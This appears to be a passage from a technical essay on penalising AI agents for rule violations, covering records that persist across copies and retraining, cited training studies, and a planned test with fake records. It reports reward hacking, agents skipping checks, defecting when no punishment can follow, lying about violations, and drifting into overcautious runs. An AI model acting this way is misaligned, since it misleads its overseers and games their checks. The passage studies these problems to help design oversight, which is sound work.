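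### After retraining, copying or a memory wipe

Retraining an agent makes its old record weaker evidence of how it will behave. But if retraining also cancelled the penalty for past violations, an owner could avoid punishment by making a tiny change to the model. The penalty should therefore stay with the owner, while predictions about the new version's behavior should depend on new tests.

Suppose the old version of an agent skipped 12% of its checks, and retraining is equally likely to have cut this to 2% or left it unchanged. After 28 tests without a skip, the probability that the fix worked is about 95%. The developer can run these tests before the agent returns to work, so nobody has to wait for the old record to fade. However, the tests must resemble real work, or the agent may behave well only when tested.

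A copy should inherit the original's bad record, since copying would otherwise be another form of whitewashing. Copies should share one balance of credit with the original. If an agent has enough credit to skip three checks and each of ten copies inherits all of it, the owner can skip 30. Copies should also share one record of warnings, because 100 copies with separate records would get 100 free first offences.

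False positives can make a shared record look bad even when every copy is honest. Suppose 100 honest copies share a record, each flag lasts six steps, and the monitor wrongly flags each copy at 1% of steps. The record would be bad 99.8% of the time. For a large group, the designer should compare the rate of violations with the monitor's error rate. A single serious, confirmed violation can still justify stopping every copy, since they may all have the same flaw.

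Clearing an agent's memory leaves its weights unchanged, so most of the evidence in its record still applies. The exception is a violation caused by something in the memory, such as a malicious instruction the agent had saved. Clearing the memory fixes that problem, and the operator can lift the restrictions once tests confirm that the fix worked. In every other case, the record should survive the wipe, so it should be stored where neither the agent nor its operator can erase it. The operator should then tell the agent about its record, since the agent no longer remembers the violation.

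## Training and testing language models with remembered penalties

An operator can tell a language model about its record of violations, but the model may not change its behaviour in response. During training, the record can change the model's behaviour even if the model never sees it, because the training program can keep the record and use it to set penalties.

Suppose a program trains the payments agent over thousands of runs and counts the skipped checks. It subtracts 6 from the reward for each skip, and raises the penalty to 8 if skips are still common after a while. Most training methods credit an action only with rewards from the same run, so they don't account for how a skip affects penalties in later runs. The agent becomes less likely to skip checks, but it has no standing to protect, so it can't save up credit, wait for a flag to expire or give up because its record is hopeless.

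The agent could learn to do all of these if its record were part of its input. Fading a visible record lets one agent recover from its own violation, while a training program that lowers a penalty over time stops discouraging that violation in every later run.

### Heavier penalties for repeated mistakes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, used a hidden record to stop models from repeating the same mistakes in mathematics. For each problem, the training program stores a numerical fingerprint of every wrong answer, taken from the model's internal calculations as it begins to state its result. It then groups similar fingerprints, which tend to come from similar reasoning. A wrong answer in a group $C$ with $|C|$ members loses

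$$\min\big(\alpha \log(|C|+1),\ \beta\big)$$

For two of the three models, $\alpha$ was 0.1 and $\beta$ was 0.2. With these values, the penalty is 0.11 in a group of two and reaches its maximum of 0.2 in a group of seven. The first pass through the problems only builds the memory.

The cap limits the penalty for each mistake but not the total, so the fiftieth mistake of a kind still adds a penalty of 0.2.

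The next table gives the average share of problems that each model solved in a single attempt, across five tests.

| Model | Same training without the memory | With the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.1% | 66.7% |

When the program put every mistake by Qwen2.5-Math-7B into a single group, the model scored 55.1%, slightly worse than with no memory. Differences this small could be chance, but they fit the idea that a record should distinguish between kinds of violation. Liu and colleagues kept old mistakes at full weight, although the model that made them had since changed, so their experiments don't show whether a memory that fades would work better. Wrong answers also differ from violations in that the model gains nothing from them.

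### Penalizing single actions, then stopping

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalize an agent for breaking rules on the way to its goal. A common training method has a model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing. But if only some of those attempts broke a rule, penalizing them makes the scores differ, so the model can still learn to follow the rule.

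In one system, a program checks each action against fixed rules, such as not repeating a request that someone has just refused. It attaches a penalty to the offending action and a credit to the action that complies, and the agent still earns a reward for completing the task. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, a small model trained this way committed 0.66 violations per run, compared with 3.71 for a model trained only on results. It also took about three times as many productive actions, so the drop in violations didn't simply come from doing less. But both models solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so this test is weak evidence about more capable agents.

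A penalty works badly as the only training signal, because the surest way to avoid it is to do nothing. Li and Shi trained a model to write proofs with a penalty for each failed step and no reward for a finished proof. Success fell to zero in all three training runs. When they added a credit for progress, one run in three recovered. A payments agent trained only on penalties for skipped checks could learn to send no payments.

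False positives can also undermine the training. In a customer service task, Li and Shi replaced the fixed rules with the model's own judgement of its conduct. The model caught every violation but had a false positive rate of about 6%. Agents trained on its judgements still committed 0.94 violations per run, compared with 0.38 under the fixed rules, a difference Li and Shi attribute to the false positives.

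A reward can't reinforce good conduct that the agent never tries. In another test, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could change a protected file. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its prompt included the rule. Every training method based on rewards alone failed, but a single demonstration solved the problem. A designer who wants an agent to disclose and repair its violations may likewise have to show it how.

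Once nearly all runs comply, Li and Shi gradually reduce the penalties and credits for individual steps to zero. In one file-handling task, agents trained without this reduction drifted into long, overcautious runs and completed fewer tasks. In theorem proving, where the credit rewarded real progress toward a proof, phasing it out made no clear difference.

Phasing out the penalty is safer for Li and Shi's rules than for the payments agent's, because their rules don't determine whether the task succeeds. The payments agent gains 5 each time it skips a check. If training continued after the penalty reached zero, any skip the agent happened to try would earn more than checking, and it would learn to skip again. When an agent gains by breaking a rule, the designer should keep the penalty until training ends.

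### Penalties that come back

A designer can't always list the faults in advance. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models to counsel patients and write stories. The reward came from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. Models can exploit such a predictor, and without extra penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

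Every five training steps, a language model examines 32 recent responses and can propose a new penalty. A judge then applies all active penalties to every response, and each fault found takes 0.5 off the reward. The program drops a penalty once the fault no longer appears in any of the sampled responses, which is a form of conditional reset.

The program found 20 faults in counselling and 15 in story writing over 200 steps. Some disappeared within a few steps, and the program removed their penalties. The most common faults persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed until the end. In story writing, the program introduced a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and had to reintroduce it at step 45. At the end of training, the counselling model scored 3.80 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.37 without the penalties. The writing model scored 60.5 out of 100, compared with 54.8 without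 them.

Baldo and colleagues also retrained the preference predictor to recognize the counselling faults, but the next counselling model still exploited the predictor, mostly through different faults. A designer should therefore keep checking for new faults, and for old ones after their penalties end. Detecting rare violations requires large samples. If an agent skips a check in 1% of runs, a sample of 32 runs has a 72% chance of containing no skips, compared with 0.6% for a sample of 512.

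### Forgiveness and fines

Repeated games give some evidence of how language models respond to a visible record, though the record is of another player's conduct. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) measures forgiveness as the share of an opponent's defections after which a player cooperates in the next round. Fudenberg and colleagues would count some of this as leniency, since it includes players who never punished at all. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. Google's Gemini 3 models almost never cooperated after a defection. Unlike most models, LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation.

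The paper suggests that forgiveness rates of 4% to 9% prevent players from getting stuck in mutual defection. That seems optimistic, because if both players cooperate 4.5% of the time after a defection, it takes about eleven rounds on average before either one cooperates again, and these games had only ten. Several Gemini models also cooperated through round nine and defected in round ten, when no punishment could follow. A planner would do the same, which is a reason to test how models behave when a record is about to stop mattering.

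A model's apology is poor evidence that it will behave better. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), models often expressed an intention to rebuild cooperation and then defected. Some described the defecting option as the cooperative one, so they may have misread the game rather than tried to deceive.

Fines seem to affect some models. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) measured how often agents complied with a rule under different fines, with 25 runs per condition. In some conditions, the agents learned that another agent had paid the fine or escaped it.

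| Model | No fine | Small fine | Large fine | Small fine, another agent paid | Small fine, another agent escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 68% | 92% | 79% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 38% | 96% | 100% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32% | 0% | 92% | 40% | 0% |

A small fine lowered compliance in four of the five models, perhaps because it made the violation look like something the agent could pay for. Qwen's drop was only four runs out of 25, but Kimi's was too large to dismiss. If small penalties on an agent's record have the same effect, a fading penalty could lower compliance near the end, when it is small but not yet zero, though nobody seems to have tested this.

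### When a bad record becomes an example to follow

A language model predicts how a text continues, so a record of misbehaviour in its context may lead to more misbehaviour, regardless of any penalties attached to it. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 models on 100 short scenarios. Each scenario listed three harmful actions the agent had supposedly taken, such as buying leaked exam questions. The model then chose one of four next steps, two safe and two unsafe.

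With a neutral prompt and a history of harmful actions, several leading models never chose an unsafe step, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 76% of scenarios. Adding one sentence that told the model to stay consistent with its earlier strategy raised the unsafe share from 0% to 98% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0% to 96% for GPT-5.5. The instruction alone wasn't the cause, because no model exceeded 8% with the same sentence and a safe history. The number of harmful actions needed to change a model's behavior also varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched after one, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or less after one and rose to 76% after two.

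The neutral prompt always came with a harmful history, so its results don't show whether the history made things worse. Gemini's 76% also fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado reordered the options. The models only named a choice, which is easier than carrying it out.

How a model's past behaviour is presented to it can strongly affect what it does next. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put risky financial advice in models' contexts and measured how often the models gave misaligned answers to other questions. When the advice appeared as a log of the assistant's own replies, the rate was 3.9%, and adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised it to 52.3%. Labelling the advice as negative examples removed the effect. An operator should therefore give an agent a short list of violations, marked as violations, and avoid raw transcripts and instructions to be consistent.

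Even correct actions can make later violations more likely. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided which items in a queue to release. After correctly releasing one item, every model tested became more likely to release a similar item that the rules restricted. Stating each item's status removed most of the effect. If the payments agent is allowed to skip the check for one trusted supplier, its record should include the reason.

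Good histories may even influence models more than bad ones do. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) gave eight models stories about past moral or immoral conduct before presenting the same decision. In seven of the models, the good histories shifted the chance of a moral choice more than the bad ones did, and the difference was statistically significant in five. In four models, the effect was weaker when the history belonged to someone else.

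Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* that language models became more antisocial after playing games together, especially when other players were malicious. Occasionally reminding a model of its original traits countered this better than repeating its whole prompt.

### A test with planted records

A designer can test how an agent responds to its record by giving copies of the agent the same task but different records. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations don't measure this response, since all their agents started with the same reputation.

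Suppose the designer gives the payments agent these rules. Skipping a check still gains the agent 5, but it also brings a flag, which takes away 2 per step until the agent has run six checks in a row. The tenth skip makes the flag permanent. An agent that runs 100 checks in a row may skip three without penalty. The table shows what two simple kinds of agent would do with each record.

| Planted record | Penalty for one more skip | Agent that weighs penalties | Agent that copies its past |
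|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: 20 checks, no skips | About 10 | Checks | Checks |
| Slightly bad: one skip, three more checks to clear it | About 6 | Checks | Skips sometimes |
| Hopeless: ten skips, then three checks, permanent flag | 0 | Skips | Skips often |
| Very good: 100 checks, three free skips | 0 | Skips | Checks |
| One step from expiry: one skip, one more check to clear it | About 10 | Checks | Skips sometimes |

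The very good record separates the two kinds of agent best. Both kinds skip with the hopeless record, so the designer also needs to test the same ten skips and three checks under a rule that lets three more checks clear the flag. Under that rule, one more skip brings a penalty of about 6 instead of 0. The agent's history hasn't changed, so if it skips less often, it is responding to the penalty.

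The gains and losses should affect the agent's work as well as its points. For example, the check could use up time before a deadline, and the agent could lose a useful tool after a flag. The designer can then run the test as follows.

1. Prepare several hundred different payments and use the same ones with every record.
2. Write all the records in the same format and at about the same length, so that only their content differs.
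3. Let the agent do the whole job with working tools in a sandbox, a closed test environment where no real money moves.
4. Use the logs to measure how often the agent skips the check, how often it completes the payment correctly, and how often it admits a skip in its final report.
5. After each run, ask the agent whether it believes the record is its own.

Completion rates matter because an agent that responds to a hopeless record by refusing all work would commit no violations. When measuring disclosure, the designer should watch for agents that ask permission after the fact. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), agents that asked permission after a violation lied about the violation 70% of the time, compared with 8% for the others.

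Models can sometimes tell that a history is fake. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted misaligned actions into models' histories and asked the models whether they had produced those actions. Claude Opus 4.5 denied producing them in 88% of these histories. A model that recognizes a planted record may behave better than it would with a real one. But a denial isn't fully reliable evidence that a model has recognized a fake, since Claude Opus 4.6 also denied producing most of its own successful coding work. A useful cross-check is to tempt some agents to skip checks earlier in the same run, so that their bad records are real.

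### Adding false accusations

The designer should then repeat the test with the three bad records changed to list violations that the agent didn't commit. In one version, the agent's log shows that it ran the checks, which gives the agent evidence to contest the accusation. In the other, the log is missing, as it would be after a memory wipe.

If the agent skips more checks after a false accusation than it does with a clean record, the monitor's mistakes are causing real violations. The designer then has a stronger reason to let flags expire or to offer appeals. The agent might also admit to skips that never happened, especially if its training rewarded confessions. When the agent has the log, it should dispute the flag and keep running the checks.

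### How many runs the test needs

In *The Agent Knew*, four open models knowingly broke a rule in 2% to 13% of runs, so a violation rate of 5% with a clean record is realistic. Suppose the designer wants to detect a rise to 10% with a bad record. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs for each record is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

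where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two violation rates.

| Violation rates to tell apart | Runs needed for each record |
|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 5% and 15% | 140 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

With only 100 runs per record, the test would detect a rise from 5% to 10% about a quarter of the time. Testing five true records and three false accusations at 430 runs each takes about 3,400 runs. If the designer compares the clean record with each of the other four true records, a stricter standard is sensible because each comparison could produce a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk of a false alarm among the four comparisons raises the runs needed per record from 430 to about 610.

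The formula also assumes the runs are independent. A designer learns less from running the same payment ten times than from running ten different payments once each. If each payment is run ten times and the results of those runs have a correlation of 0.1, for example, the test needs about 820 runs per record instead of 430.

Disclosure is harder to measure because only runs in which the agent commits a violation count. At a violation rate of 5%, 430 runs contain about 22 violations. Distinguishing a 50% disclosure rate from a 70% one takes about 90 violations per record, or 1,800 runs. The designer can get more violations per run by making the check slower or the deadline tighter, but the violation rates will then be higher than in ordinary work.
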